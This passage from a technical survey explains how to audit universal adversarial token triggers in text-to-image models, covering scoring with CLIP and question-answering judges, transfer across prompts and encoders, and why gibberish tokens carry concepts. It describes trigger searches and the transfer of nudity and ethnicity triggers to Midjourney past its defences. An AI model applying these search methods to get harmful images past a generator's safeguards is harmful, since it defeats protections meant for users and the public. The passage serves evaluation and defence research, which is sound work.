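CLIP both guides the search and scores the pictures, which could make the scores unreliable. *GLIDE* (2021), a paper about an early OpenAI image generator, contains a well-known example of this problem. It compared two ways to make pictures follow their captions more closely. CLIP guidance adjusts the picture during generation to raise CLIP's score, whereas classifier-free guidance does not use CLIP. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more, but people found that the pictures made with classifier-free guidance matched their captions better. *GLIDE* suggests that CLIP guidance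 may have been finding pictures that fool CLIP.

The danger is smaller with SGS, which changes only the text and never uses a picture's score. CLIP also compares the picture with a fixed sentence, not with the trigger. A trigger that exploits an oddity of the text encoder therefore scores well only if the generator draws something that CLIP's image encoder recognises as snow. The scores also agree with the human study, which is evidence against the results being an artefact of CLIP. However, the search and the score can still share CLIP's associations. If CLIP links flags with a politician, the search may find tokens that produce flags, and the pictures will score highly for the politician.

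The danger grows if the auditor generates pictures with several triggers and keeps the one with the highest SemSR. Bhatnagar studied a similar selection, in which a vision-language model picked the best of 16 pictures from an ordinary generator. People judged its picks correct 5.5 percentage points less often than single pictures from a version of the generator with extra training. An automatic judge of the same kind as the picker put the picks 0.5 points ahead. It passed 34.7% of the wrong picks, compared with 18.8% of the wrong pictures from the generator with extra training.

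A detector similar to the one used in the extra training made the opposite error, showing a deficit of 10.8 points. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge that differs from both the selection method and the training reward, or checking the selected pictures by hand. So SemSR can be used to choose among candidate triggers, but something other than CLIP should then score the chosen one on new pictures.

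SemSR can also exceed 1. Zhai and colleagues report a value of 1.02 for oil painting, so the shift from the explicit prompt is a reference point rather than the "theoretical maximum" they call it. A value slightly above 1 most likely means that the trigger and the explicit prompt are equally strong. A value far above 1 would be a warning sign that the image may have lost its original subject. For example, an empty snowfield may match "A picture of winter with snow" better than a cyclist in the snow does. If the snowfield scores 0.30 in the earlier example, SemSR is (0.30 − 0.18) / 0.08 = 1.5, even though the cyclist has vanished.

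SemSR therefore needs a companion score for the original content. CLIP's similarity between the triggered picture and the original caption may be unreliable for this purpose, because CLIP can overlook severe damage. In *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026), a study of generated 3D scenes, people compared intact scenes with versions whose layout had been scrambled. They noticed the scrambling 82.3% of the time, whereas CLIP gave the intact scene the higher score in only 16 of 25 pairs. CLIP's score also changed at least as much between camera angles that people considered equivalent as it did with scrambling. An estimate from 25 pairs is rough, but it is a good reason to check for the cyclist and the bicycle directly.

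### Detectors, question-answering models and people

One direct check is to run an object detector, which searches a picture for a fixed list of things. Yang and colleagues used one to score MMP-Attack. Detectors trained on COCO recognize about 80 kinds of object, including people and bicycles, so they can test whether the cyclist is still in the picture, but not whether the snow or the oil painting style is.

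*GenEval* (2023), a benchmark for image generators, compared its detector with human judgement. The two agreed on 83% of pictures, close to the 88% agreement between pairs of people. Where all five annotators agreed, the detector matched them in 91% of cases and CLIP matched them in 87%. The detector had trouble with clip art. It might have similar trouble with oil paintings, and an auditor could then mistake a change of style for the loss of the bicycle.

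A detector can also become outdated. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgements on pictures from eight generators. The original GenEval benchmark's score was within about 3 percentage points of the human score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, people accepted 93.1% of the pictures but the benchmark accepted only 75.4%. This seems to be partly because newer generators draw objects in ways that were missing from the detector's training data. An audit of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can probably rely on this detector, but an audit of a current model needs a newer judge.

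Vision-language models that answer questions can handle a wider range of concepts. The auditor gives the model the picture and asks "Is there snow in this picture?" or "Is this an oil painting?" The probability of "yes" can serve as a graded score and replace CLIP's similarity in the SemSR formula.

In the entity-swap study, Shahgir and colleagues compared such models with the majority view of three people on 200 pictures:

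| Judge | Agreement, two classes | Agreement, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86% | 79% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83% | 76% |
| CLIP | 70% | 62% |
| CLIP, higher resolution | 68% | 60% |

In the two-class test, the judge classifies pictures only by whether the swap succeeded. The three-class test also separates failed pictures that still match the original text from those that don't. CLIP's disadvantage is unlikely to come from a badly chosen threshold, since Shahgir and colleagues chose the one that gave the best result. With a sample of 200 pictures, the margin of error is about 5 points for InstructBLIP and 6 for CLIP, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference between them.

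Their three classes would not suit an audit of triggers, because pictures that match both texts share a class with pictures that match neither. A trigger fully succeeds when the picture shows both the original content and the target concept, whereas a picture with neither is ruined. The audit therefore needs to check separately whether a picture shows the target concept and whether it keeps the original content.

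More recent studies support asking one question per element. Kamath and colleagues score a picture by asking about each object, attribute and relation in the prompt and taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct answers. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so one very low value pulls down the whole score. With invented probabilities for a snow trigger, this gives:

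| Picture | Man | Bike | Snow | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in the snow | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cyclist, no snow | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Empty snowfield | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The geometric mean is high only when the original content and the target concept appear together. This is close to the condition expressed by ⊕ in the definition of a trigger, but the mean doesn't reflect whether the man is riding the bike unless the auditor adds a question about that.

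On their own benchmark, Kamath and colleagues measured how often a judge gives a correct picture a higher score than an incorrect one. Asking separate questions did so 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for asking a single question about the whole prompt. The single-question method also agreed less with people on pictures from generators released after the judge. Asking separate questions reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

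In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from asking about each element of the prompt separately. They had three people label each of 600 pictures whose prompts contained up to two positive and two negated statements, such as "a non-red cup". The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B's agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 48.2 with one question about the whole prompt and 74.3 with one question per element. On this scale, 0 is agreement no better than chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

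Negated questions made all eight question-answering judges less accurate, by 1.3 to 18.8 points. An auditor counting pictures without snow should therefore ask "Is there snow?" and count the "no" answers, rather than ask whether the picture is free of snow.

Elfatairy and colleagues also compared how the judges ranked the pictures, using Kendall's tau, which is 100 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Their own detector-based method scored 65.1, Qwen3-VL-32B 63.3 and CLIP 13.1. One person compared with the majority of the others scored 71.1. CLIP's score is unfairly low as a guide to SemSR, because CLIP handles negation badly and the fixed sentences contain none. On prompts with a single positive statement, CLIP scored 38.5, still well below Qwen3-VL-32B's 66.8.

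Other evaluations also found limited agreement between CLIP's scores and human ratings. In the comparison by Kasaei and colleagues, CLIP was not among the two best measures in any of eight categories, and its correlation with human scores ranged from 0.22 for counting objects to 0.54 for texture. For AI-made art, which is relevant to the oil painting target, *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.4 between CLIP's scores and people's ratings of how well pictures followed their prompts. *KnowVis* (2026) found weak and sometimes negative correlations for prompts that require world knowledge.

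These correlations are for single pictures with many different prompts. SemSR averages over 1,000 captions and always uses the same sentence for a given concept, so much of the error in individual scores cancels out, which is probably why SemSR matches the human study better than the correlations suggest. But averaging cannot remove a systematic error, such as a tendency to give higher scores to images with flags when the target is a politician.

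Kasaei and colleagues found that scores from question-answering models often saturate near 1, so a light snowfall and a blizzard may both get 0.99. CLIP's score is noisier but varies more smoothly with the strength of a concept. The two methods therefore complement each other. SemSR measures the size of the shift, and separate questions establish whether the concept and the original content are visible.

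*JoLT* (2026) compared nine measures of how well pictures match their prompts and found strong correlations only between closely related ones, such as two variants of the CLIP score. Measures from different families all correlated weakly, so a result that holds under both CLIP and a question-answering model is more convincing than one that holds under two versions of CLIP.

The extra computation is modest. Elfatairy and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B took 0.49 seconds per picture, answering between four and five questions about each. At that speed, checking the original, triggered and explicit pictures for 1,000 captions takes about 25 minutes on one high-end graphics card.

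People should still label a sample by hand, because the judge's error rates on the audited pictures are otherwise unknown. With such a sample, the auditor can also correct the automatic success rate. If the judge passes a share h of the correct pictures and a share f of the wrong ones, then

true share ≈ (share that the judge passes − f) / (h − f)

In Bhatnagar's study, the vision-language judge passed 77.1% of the selected pictures, including 95.0% of the correct ones and 34.7% of the wrong ones. The corrected share is (0.771 − 0.347) / (0.950 − 0.347) = 0.70, the same as the share people accepted. The two match automatically here because all the figures come from the same pictures, but the formula also works when people label only a random sample of a larger set. The judge's error rates differed between the two sets of pictures, so an audit should estimate them separately for triggered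 and explicit pictures.

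## Testing a trigger on other positions, prompts and models

The SemSR values for Stable Diffusion 1.4 come from triggers at the front of captions about people. A trigger that scores well there may fail at the end of a prompt, in a prompt about a mountain or in another generator. An auditor should change these conditions one at a time, because if a trigger fails after several changes at once, the auditor can't tell which change caused the failure.

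### Moving the trigger within the prompt

Zhai and colleagues ran separate searches with the trigger at the start of the caption, directly before the word for a person, and at the end. They then tested the triggers from each search in all three positions. The triggers worked in their original position and still had an effect when moved. Whatever their original position, they were generally stronger at the start or before the word for a person than at the end.

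A trigger's SemSR can drop after a move because the new position is weak or because the trigger depends on its original position. Suppose a snow trigger found by searching at the start of the prompt scores 0.80 there and 0.50 at the end. If a trigger found by searching at the end scores only 0.55 there, most of the drop comes from the weak position. If it scores 0.80, the first trigger depends on its original position. A moved trigger therefore needs to be compared with one found for the new position and with random tokens in that position.

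Zhai and colleagues explain the pattern by concluding that triggers work better near the thing they are meant to change. MS-COCO captions usually mention the person early, so a trigger at the start is also near the person. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with captions like "A man rides a bike", where the start and the place before "man" are only one word apart.

CLIP's left-to-right processing could also explain the pattern. A four-token trigger placed before a 12-token caption can change all 12 caption vectors, but one placed after it changes none. Either way, the trigger affects the end marker and the 59 padding positions, so a trigger at the end would be weaker but could still work.

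Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Follow the Flow* on how much a trigger's position matters. They generated pictures from a single token's vector, replacing all the others with padding vectors, and checked what the pictures showed. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, one summary token carried most of the meaning. If that token comes after the trigger wherever the trigger is placed, moving the trigger should reduce its effect only moderately.

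Inserting a word at the start of the prompt also did the most damage in a test on video generators. In *T2VAttack*, Li, Min and colleagues (2025) inserted one word into each prompt and measured how much worse the video matched the original prompt. On ModelScope, a video generator with a CLIP encoder, the score was 81.1 out of 100 before the insertion. It fell by 25.1 points with the word at the start, 21.6 in the middle and 20.0 at the end. When the word was placed directly before the most important word, which Li and colleagues identified by removing each word in turn, the score fell by 23.3 points, less than at the start. This is weak evidence against closeness as the main cause, because the difference is small and the experiment measured damage, not movement toward a concept.

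Captions that mention the person late would separate the two explanations. In "Beside a red bike near the harbour stands a man", a trigger at the start is early but far from "man", while one just before "man" is late but close. If closeness matters more, the trigger should work better just before "man". The result may also depend on the concept, because snow and oil paint affect the whole picture and there is less reason to expect their triggers to work better near the person.

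Moving a trigger can also change its tokens, if the last one merges with the word that now follows it. A long prompt can push a trigger past CLIP's limit of 77 positions. The start and end markers take two of these, so a four-token trigger at the end fits only if the rest of the prompt has at most 71 tokens. Otherwise, the generator cuts off part or all of the trigger, and the auditor would record a failure unrelated to the trigger's strength.

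### Testing other kinds of prompts

An average over prompts can make a trigger look more universal than it is. Suppose a trigger has a SemSR of 0.80 on 900 captions about people and 0.10 on 100 captions about landscapes. If the explicit prompts cause the same shift in both groups, the overall value is 0.73. The auditor should therefore report results for people, animals, objects and landscapes separately, and give the weakest group's result next to the average.

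A trigger that works on every prompt in a random sample may still fail on others. If it works on all n prompts, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p. The limit is 0.3% with 1,000 captions and 3% with 100 landscapes. It applies only to the kind of prompt sampled, and the auditor has to define "works" in advance, for example as a picture that shows both the snow and the original subject.

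Prompt length is worth testing separately. CAHS-Attack, a character-changing attack by Xia and colleagues, did less damage to long prompts written by ChatGPT than to short ones of the form "A photo of" plus an object. It lowered the CLIP score between pictures and prompts by 47% on the short prompts (from 0.279 to 0.149), but by only 20% on the long ones (from 0.318 to 0.253). Four older methods changed the score on long prompts by at most 0.013 and did not consistently lower it.

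These attacks were designed to cause damage, with changes fitted to each prompt. A universal trigger has to use the same few tokens everywhere, so a long prompt might dilute it at least as much. Zhai and colleagues tested on MS-COCO captions, which are mostly short. A useful test would describe the same scenes in prompts of about 10, 30 and 60 tokens, so that only the length changes.

### Two triggers in one prompt

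If triggers work on any prompt and in any position, they should also work in combination. Zhai and colleagues put one trigger at the start of a sentence and another at the end, and show three example pictures that combine a sensitive concept with a harmful one. They call the tests preliminary and give no success rates. They also argue that because triggers can be combined, they are more like a hidden vocabulary than like ordinary adversarial attacks. Daras and Dimakis had earlier combined two gibberish phrases to make harmless pictures of birds eating bugs, also without giving a success rate.

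One trigger for oil painting and one for snow are enough to measure the effect of combining triggers. The auditor generates pictures with each trigger alone and with both, then scores every picture for both concepts and for the original subject. In prompts with one trigger, random tokens should replace the other to keep all prompts the same length. If the oil painting trigger works on 90% of captions and the snow trigger on 80%, independent effects would produce both concepts in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the pictures made with both triggers. A much lower share would mean the triggers interfere with each other.

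The order of the triggers probably matters with CLIP. Adding a snow trigger at the end doesn't change the vectors of the front trigger or the caption, but the front trigger does affect the vectors of the snow trigger, so the test should include both orders.

### A new search or a finished trigger

Rerunning the search on a new model shows whether triggers exist there. Inserting a trigger from the old model unchanged shows whether that trigger transfers. A model may have triggers of its own even if those found on other models have no effect on it. Someone with access to its text encoder could then still exploit it, but someone who relied on triggers from other models could not.

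Zhai and colleagues reran SGS on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and an early latent diffusion model that uses the language model BERT as its encoder. They show example pictures in which the triggers worked, but report no SemSR values or success rates. The examples are evidence that the search can find working triggers on each model, but they don't show how often or how strongly those triggers work.

Their account of the encoders is also inconsistent. The appendix states that SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 have the same CLIP text encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.4, though with different structures and parameters. But the main text lists CLIP ViT-L for version 1.4, OpenCLIP ViT-H for version 2.1, and both CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG for SDXL. (OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and the letters after ViT indicate the size.) *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives the same pair for SDXL,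 so the main text is almost certainly right.

SGS uses only the text encoder, so rerunning it on an identical encoder would repeat the same search, and only the pictures could provide new evidence. Because these models have different encoders, each rerun is a new test of the search. The rerun on the BERT model is the strongest test because its encoder isn't a form of CLIP.

Zhai and colleagues don't explain how they searched with SDXL's two encoders. In a similar search, *Robustness in Both Domains* averaged over both encoders to find small spelling changes that move a prompt's vectors as far as possible from the original. For a trigger search, the auditor could average the two losses. Suppose trigger A has losses of 0.2 and 0.6 on the two encoders, and trigger B has 0.35 on both. B has the lower average, 0.35 against 0.40, but a search on the first encoder alone would choose A. Whether B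 also gives better pictures depends on how much the generator relies on each encoder, so both triggers are worth trying.

For a transfer test, the auditor should choose the triggers before seeing any pictures from the new model. If 50 triggers are tested and only the three that transfer are reported, readers learn little about the other 47. The auditor should also calculate SemSR using original and explicit pictures from the new model, because it may respond more or less strongly to the words "oil painting". Finally, a trigger found by running the search on the new model shows what was achievable there. Success rates can be substantial between related models. The suffixes of Yang and colleagues worked in half to two thirds of images when moved between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, but those suffixes replaced objects.

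In their main experiments, Zhai and colleagues tested transfer on Midjourney, an online service whose encoder they could not inspect. They tried triggers for two harmful concepts and one sensitive concept on three versions of the model, with mixed success. The nudity trigger failed on version 5, and the ethnicity trigger rarely worked on version 6. They conclude that Midjourney lacks an adequate defence against a diverse range of triggers. The examples show that some triggers can transfer to a closed service, but they don't include success rates from which to judge how many do.

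The failures are also hard to interpret, because a different encoder, a filter or a lack of suitable training pictures could each explain why a nudity trigger fails. Testing a harmless trigger, such as the one for snow, would help to separate these causes, since operators have no reason to block snow. If the snow trigger transferred and the nudity trigger didn't, a filter or the training data would be a more likely cause than the encoder. Both versions date from 2023, so the results are of little use for judging the service today.

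### The encoders of current generators

The encoders in open image generators have changed a lot since these experiments. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* lists those of Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models, and NVIDIA's model card *qwen image* (2026) covers Qwen-Image. *SeFi-Image* (2026) and *i1* describe their own designs. T5 is a Google language model that developers often use as an encoder, and Qwen, Mistral and Gemma are families of language models.

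| Generator | Year | Text encoder | Can later words change the vectors of earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2022 | CLIP ViT-L | No |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | No |
| SDXL | 2023 | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | No |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | The two encoders of SDXL, plus T5-XXL | Only in T5 |
| FLUX.1 | 2024 | T5-XXL, plus a summary vector from CLIP ViT-L | Only in T5 |
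| FLUX.2 | 2025 | Mistral or Qwen3, depending on the version | No |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL | No |
| SeFi-Image | 2026 | Qwen3-VL | No |
| i1 | 2026 | T5Gemma | Yes |

The table's four generators from 2025 and 2026 are examples of current designs, not a ranking, and none of them uses CLIP to encode prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks models by blind votes from users. In one 2026 version, the leading models with public weights were Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image, HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604 and ERNIE Image. A later version, which includes models from September 2026, ranks OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 models first and second. Outsiders cannot run a gradient search on such closed models and can only try existing triggers.

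The last column of the table matters for the position test because T5 processes text in both directions, so a trigger at the end can change the vectors for the words before it. Kaplan and colleagues examined 15,950 pairs of words or phrases in FLUX.1-schnell, which relies mainly on T5, and found that one had altered the other in about 11%. Earlier words altered later ones about as often as the reverse. In "a pool by a table", for example, the vector for "pool" came to represent a pool table. If word order explains why triggers at the end are weak in CLIP, the gap between start and end should be smaller with T5. Nobody seems to have tested this with triggers.

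Zhai and colleagues write that SGS needs only minimal changes for other encoders. That may hold for a single encoder with a summary vector, but the newer designs raise some difficulties:

- SGS compares one vector per prompt. SeFi-Image instead combines vectors from several layers of Qwen3-VL for every token, with no single vector trained to summarise the prompt. An auditor could compare the averages over all the tokens, but would first have to check that this predicts the pictures.
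- Qwen-Image puts a fixed instruction before the user's prompt, asking for a description of colours, shapes, textures and so on. As *i1* explains, it then discards the instruction's vectors and keeps those of the prompt. The search has to include the instruction, because it changes the vectors of everything after it. A trigger at the start of the prompt is also no longer at the start of the encoder's input.
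- CLIP and T5 split text differently. T5 has its own list of about 32,000 tokens, so four CLIP tokens may become seven T5 tokens, and the gradients for the two lists cannot simply be added. The search could propose swaps with one encoder and check the typed text with both.

A trigger found on Stable Diffusion may not transfer to a model such as FLUX.1, which encodes prompts with both T5 and CLIP. According to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025), T5 gives the model a vector for each of up to 512 tokens, whereas CLIP gives it only a summary vector. A trigger fitted to CLIP would therefore affect the image through CLIP's single vector, while T5 would split the same characters into tokens that the search didn't cover.

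### Evidence from models with newer encoders

No published study seems to have tested universal semantic triggers on an image generator that uses T5 or a large language model as its encoder. Xia and colleagues still ran all their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in November 2025. *Tuning Just Enough* examined the three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3, but it studied backdoors that an attacker adds through training. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial prompts made for Stable Diffusion often fail on FLUX.1, partly because of T5, but it tested other attacks and doesn't measure how often universal triggers succeed.

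The image networks have changed as well. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* tested how much they depend on context by replacing each word's vector with the average of its vectors at the same position in unrelated sentences. A vision-language model compared the resulting pictures with pictures made from the original vectors. On one set of prompts, the pictures without context were at least as good in 0.2% of cases for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for SDXL. For Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, the share was at least 65% on most prompt sets.

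The older models use a design called a U-Net, and the newer ones use transformers. When both designs used the same T5 encoder, the share was 68% for the transformer and 26% for the U-Net, so the encoder alone cannot explain the difference.

A trigger in an older model can act partly by changing the vectors of the other words. Newer image networks seem to depend less on such changes, so this effect may be weaker in them. However, the trigger's own vectors still reach the network and could affect the image directly. The experiment is inconclusive about triggers because it excluded the prompts with misspelled and rare words, which most resemble triggers.

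The video experiments of Li and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about searching with the encoder alone. They adapted the method of Zhuang and colleagues, which adds five characters to a prompt to move its vector as far as possible. The score for how well the video matches the prompt started at about 80 and fell by at most 3.3 points on the model with CLIP, 2.8 on the two with T5 and 0.8 on HunyuanVideo, which uses the language model Llama. On the CLIP model, the distance the vector moved was almost uncorrelated with the damage to the video (correlations of 0.01 to 0.08).

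Single words that Li and colleagues chose by looking at finished videos lowered the scores on the same four models by 21 to 30 points. Part of that gap comes from selection, because they generated a video for each of 64 random words and kept the worst. With only eight words to choose from, the drop on the CLIP model was 11.9 points. The experiment also doesn't cover steering toward a concept. Still, the encoder-only method did poorly even with CLIP, so such a search can fail for reasons other than a change of encoder.

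The SemSR values from 2024 therefore don't show whether current generators such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image have strong triggers. Even if a trigger from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fails on these models, other triggers may work on them.

Before relying on SGS for a new model, an auditor can check whether token sequences with a lower SGS loss move that model's pictures further toward the concept. The check needs about 30 sequences with a wide range of losses, such as random ones, intermediate results of a search and its best results. With 50 captions each, that makes 1,500 pictures, or about two hours at five seconds per picture. If the rank correlation between the loss and the shift toward the concept is close to zero, the search is optimising the wrong quantity, and the auditor should change the loss or score candidates by their pictures before concluding that the model has no triggers.

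## Why meaningless tokens can carry a concept

The reason a trigger works partly determines whether it still works on another prompt or model. One of its tokens may be an unfamiliar word for the concept, or several may be word fragments with related associations. The tokens may also have no effect individually and produce the concept only together. An auditor can usually tell which explanation applies by testing parts of the trigger separately.

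### Taking a trigger apart

A four-token trigger is short enough that an auditor can test every subset of its tokens and every ordering of the full trigger. There are 15 non-empty subsets, including the full trigger, and 23 other orderings. Testing each of these 38 versions with 50 captions requires 1,900 pictures, which take a little over two and a half hours to generate at five seconds per picture.

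Deleting a token moves everything after it forward and may join two fragments into a new word. Replacing it with a random token, different for each caption, is cleaner. To test a token alone, the auditor fills the other three places with random tokens.

A token's nearest neighbours are the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its own, and you can look them up without generating any images. If the neighbours of an odd fragment include "blizzard" and "frost", the encoder probably associates the fragment with snow.

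The table shows how three invented snow triggers might behave. All have a SemSR of 0.80, but for different reasons:

| Test | One hidden word | Several suggestive fragments | Combination only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trigger | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Strongest token alone | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Sum of the four tokens alone | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| All but the strongest token | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
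| Average of the other orders | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the last column, the separate effects add up to only 0.10, so 0.70 of the shift comes from the combination.

If two tokens in a trigger both mean snow, removing either one changes the image little, and the auditor might conclude that neither matters. Prompting the model with each token by itself prevents this mistake.

A token can also be necessary without suggesting the concept. In their entity-swap study, Shahgir and colleagues searched for a suffix that would turn a guitar in a music store into a piano, and found "serendipity upright three bank piano". All five tokens were necessary, even though one is the target word. Turning a red panda into a car took only "chained porsche". Perhaps some tokens in the longer suffix mainly suppress the guitar. A trigger for oil painting should leave the subject unchanged, but it might similarly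 contain a token that only makes the picture look less like a photograph.

### Hidden words and suggestive fragments

Gradient searches readily find hidden words. When Shahgir and colleagues blocked the token for "castle", their search found suffixes containing "palace", "chateau" or "fort" instead, or spelling "castle" in pieces, as in "cast le" and "ca st le". They report that these suffixes were just as effective. If the spaces are really part of the prompt, the tokenizer cannot rejoin the pieces into "castle", so the text encoder must be combining them.

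A short list of the tokens nearest a target word will miss some related words hidden in a trigger. Yang and colleagues barred the 20 tokens closest to each target word, but a suffix for cars still contained "buick", one for dogs contained "chihuahua" and "terrier", and one for people contained "andre washington". An auditor should therefore check well more than the 20 nearest tokens. It also helps to encode the whole trigger and compare its vector with those of a few thousand common nouns and names, since a person's name may not be close to "person" in the embedding table.

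The evidence is mixed on whether hidden words transfer well between models. One would expect them to, because any encoder trained on web captions has learned what a terrier is. Yang and colleagues' examples of successful transfer include the suffixes with "terrier" and "washington". Shahgir and colleagues, however, report that their suffixes, many of which also contain plain words for the target, did not work when moved between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, though they give no success rates for this test. They attribute the failure to training data because, they write, the two encoders have the same architecture and number of parameters. But the encoder of version 2.1 is larger, so the training data need not be the main cause.

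Fragments are harder to recognise. The bird phrase of Daras and Dimakis is probably an example, since it begins with the same tokens as the Latin names of two bird families. Kaplan and colleagues found that one fragment can carry the meaning of a whole word. In FLUX.1-schnell, "pelican" consists of the tokens "pe", "lic" and "an". When the researchers generated pictures from one token's vector at a time, "lic" produced a pelican, but "pe" and "an" did not.

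In 89% of cases, at least one token of a word or phrase was enough by itself to produce the right object. Among words and phrases with two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens could not produce the object by themselves, and removing them left about 98% of the previously correct pictures correct. A four-token trigger may likewise contain only one or two tokens that matter.

Reading tokens is a poor way to find out which ones can represent a concept. Kaplan and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (about −0.4) between a token's ability to represent a word and the number of character changes needed to turn the token into that word. For example, the "T" in "T-shirt" can represent the whole shirt. They excluded misspelled and rare words, so this correlation may not hold for the fragments in a trigger.

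The pelican experiment also differs from typing "lic" as a prompt, because the encoder processed "lic" together with "pe" and "an", so the vector for "lic" could include information from both. If a trigger token has no effect when typed alone but its vector from the full trigger does, the encoder has combined information from several tokens at that position. With CLIP, the auditor should also isolate the end marker's vector, because the other vectors often contain too little information to produce the concept.

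### When only the combination works

The best published example of a combined effect is "rwby migration reed mone", the suffix from Yang and colleagues that makes Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw birds instead of cars, although none of its four tokens does so alone. Most of the tokens still seem connected with birds. Birds migrate, and many live in reeds. RWBY is an animated series in which two characters can turn into birds, so even that token may have a connection. A separate search for a suffix that turns people into birds returned "wild blers rwby migrant", which also contains "rwby" and has "migrant" in place of "migration". Two searches are unlikely to overlap this much by chance, so these tokens are probably associated with birds in this encoder.

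The tokens' effects could then simply add up. Suppose the picture changes from a car to a bird once the text vector has moved 0.5 of the way toward "bird". If the four tokens move it by 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, each alone still produces a car, but together they move it by 0.55 and produce a bird. Dropping any of them would bring back the car, so even a trigger that needs all its tokens may work by addition.

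Alternatively, the tokens might change each other's meaning, as "hot" and "dog" do in "hot dog". An auditor can tell which explanation is right by measuring how far each token on its own moves the text vector toward the concept. If these movements add up to roughly that of the full trigger, addition is enough to explain it. Yang and colleagues don't report these measurements. They also tested only the single tokens and the full suffix, so we don't know whether two or three tokens, such as "rwby migration", would have been enough.

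Ordinary words can change each other's meaning in a text encoder. Kaplan and colleagues found that in the prompt "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", the words "bus station" turned the animal into a zebra crossing. They collected 110 prompts whose intended meaning was clear to people but whose pictures showed a different meaning. In 93% of them, the misread word already had the wrong meaning in the text encoder's output, but had the right one when they encoded it alone.

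Replacing the misread word's vector with the one encoded separately reduced such errors from 94% to 14% of prompts on FLUX.1-schnell, and from 79% to 20% on FLUX.1-dev. This is strong evidence that the encoder causes the errors. A trigger could exploit the same weakness by pushing an ambiguous word in the caption toward its other meaning, but only if the caption contains one. This weakness is therefore more likely to explain why a suffix works on one prompt than why a trigger works universally.

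### CLIP's weak sensitivity to word order

A trigger can keep some of its effect when its tokens change order, because CLIP makes little use of word order. Shahgir and colleagues, citing Yuksekgonul and colleagues, describe CLIP as behaving much like a bag-of-words model, which represents the words in a text but not how they relate to each other. Such a model can't distinguish "a dog chases a man" from "a man chases a dog".

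CLIP's training plausibly explains this. Detecting that a text mentions a dog and a man is usually enough to match it with its own picture among thousands of others. Few batches will contain a second text with the same words in a different order, so learning to distinguish word order would improve CLIP's matching very little.

CLIP is partly sensitive to word order. The triggers of Zhai and colleagues still worked at the end of the prompt but were generally weaker there, whereas moving or shuffling a trigger would make no difference to a pure bag-of-words model. Shuffling should do little harm to a trigger made of separate associations, such as "migration" and "reed". It should do more harm to one whose fragments form a word, because "pe", "lic" and "an" may no longer suggest a pelican in another order. The auditor also has to check that the shuffled text still splits into the same tokens.

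Shahgir and colleagues based their search on the bag-of-words idea. If the order of tokens and the relations between them matter little, it should be safe to replace several tokens at once. The search starts by replacing every token in the suffix at each step, then gradually lowers the chance of replacement to 25% per token. It succeeded in 26.4% of 1,000 searches, compared with 24.4% for a version that replaces one token at a time with the same amount of computation.

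They take this as support for the bag-of-words description. But the two-point difference is only about one standard error if the searches are independent, so it could easily be chance.

### Why some changes work in only one direction

The same experiment shows that a search can fail even when it may use any token. Shahgir and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of an input sentence and a target sentence that differ in one noun, such as "A swan swimming in a lake" and "A horse swimming in a lake". For each pair they ran ten searches for a five-token suffix that would make Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw the target when given the input, with success again meaning at least three matching pictures out of five. The search maximises

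cos(prompt with suffix, target sentence) − cos(prompt with suffix, input sentence)

Unlike SGS, it compares the complete rows of text vectors, which it joins into one long list per prompt.

Turning the swan into a horse failed in all ten searches, while turning the horse into a swan worked in nine of ten. The gap was smaller for a man and a woman reading in a library: the man became a woman in 70% of searches, and the woman became a man in 50%. Turning a dragon beside a treasure chest into a knight failed, as did the reverse.

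Shahgir and colleagues tested three possible explanations. The first was the difference in perplexity between the two sentences, which had almost no correlation with success (r = 0.05). Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so this result gives little support to the idea that it is easier to move from a strange sentence to a natural one.

They then generated 64 pictures per sentence to measure how reliably the model draws the target when the prompt asks for it openly. This reliability had a weak positive correlation with the suffix's success. For example, Stable Diffusion often fails to draw "a dragon guarding a treasure", and a suffix is unlikely to do better than the sentence itself.

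The last measure concerns the model's default preference. They replaced the noun with a padding token, which gives a sentence like "A ___ swimming in a lake", and calculated

Δ = cos(target sentence, blank sentence) − cos(input sentence, blank sentence)

Δ had a moderate negative correlation with success. Combining it with the reliability measure separated easy pairs from hard ones quite well:

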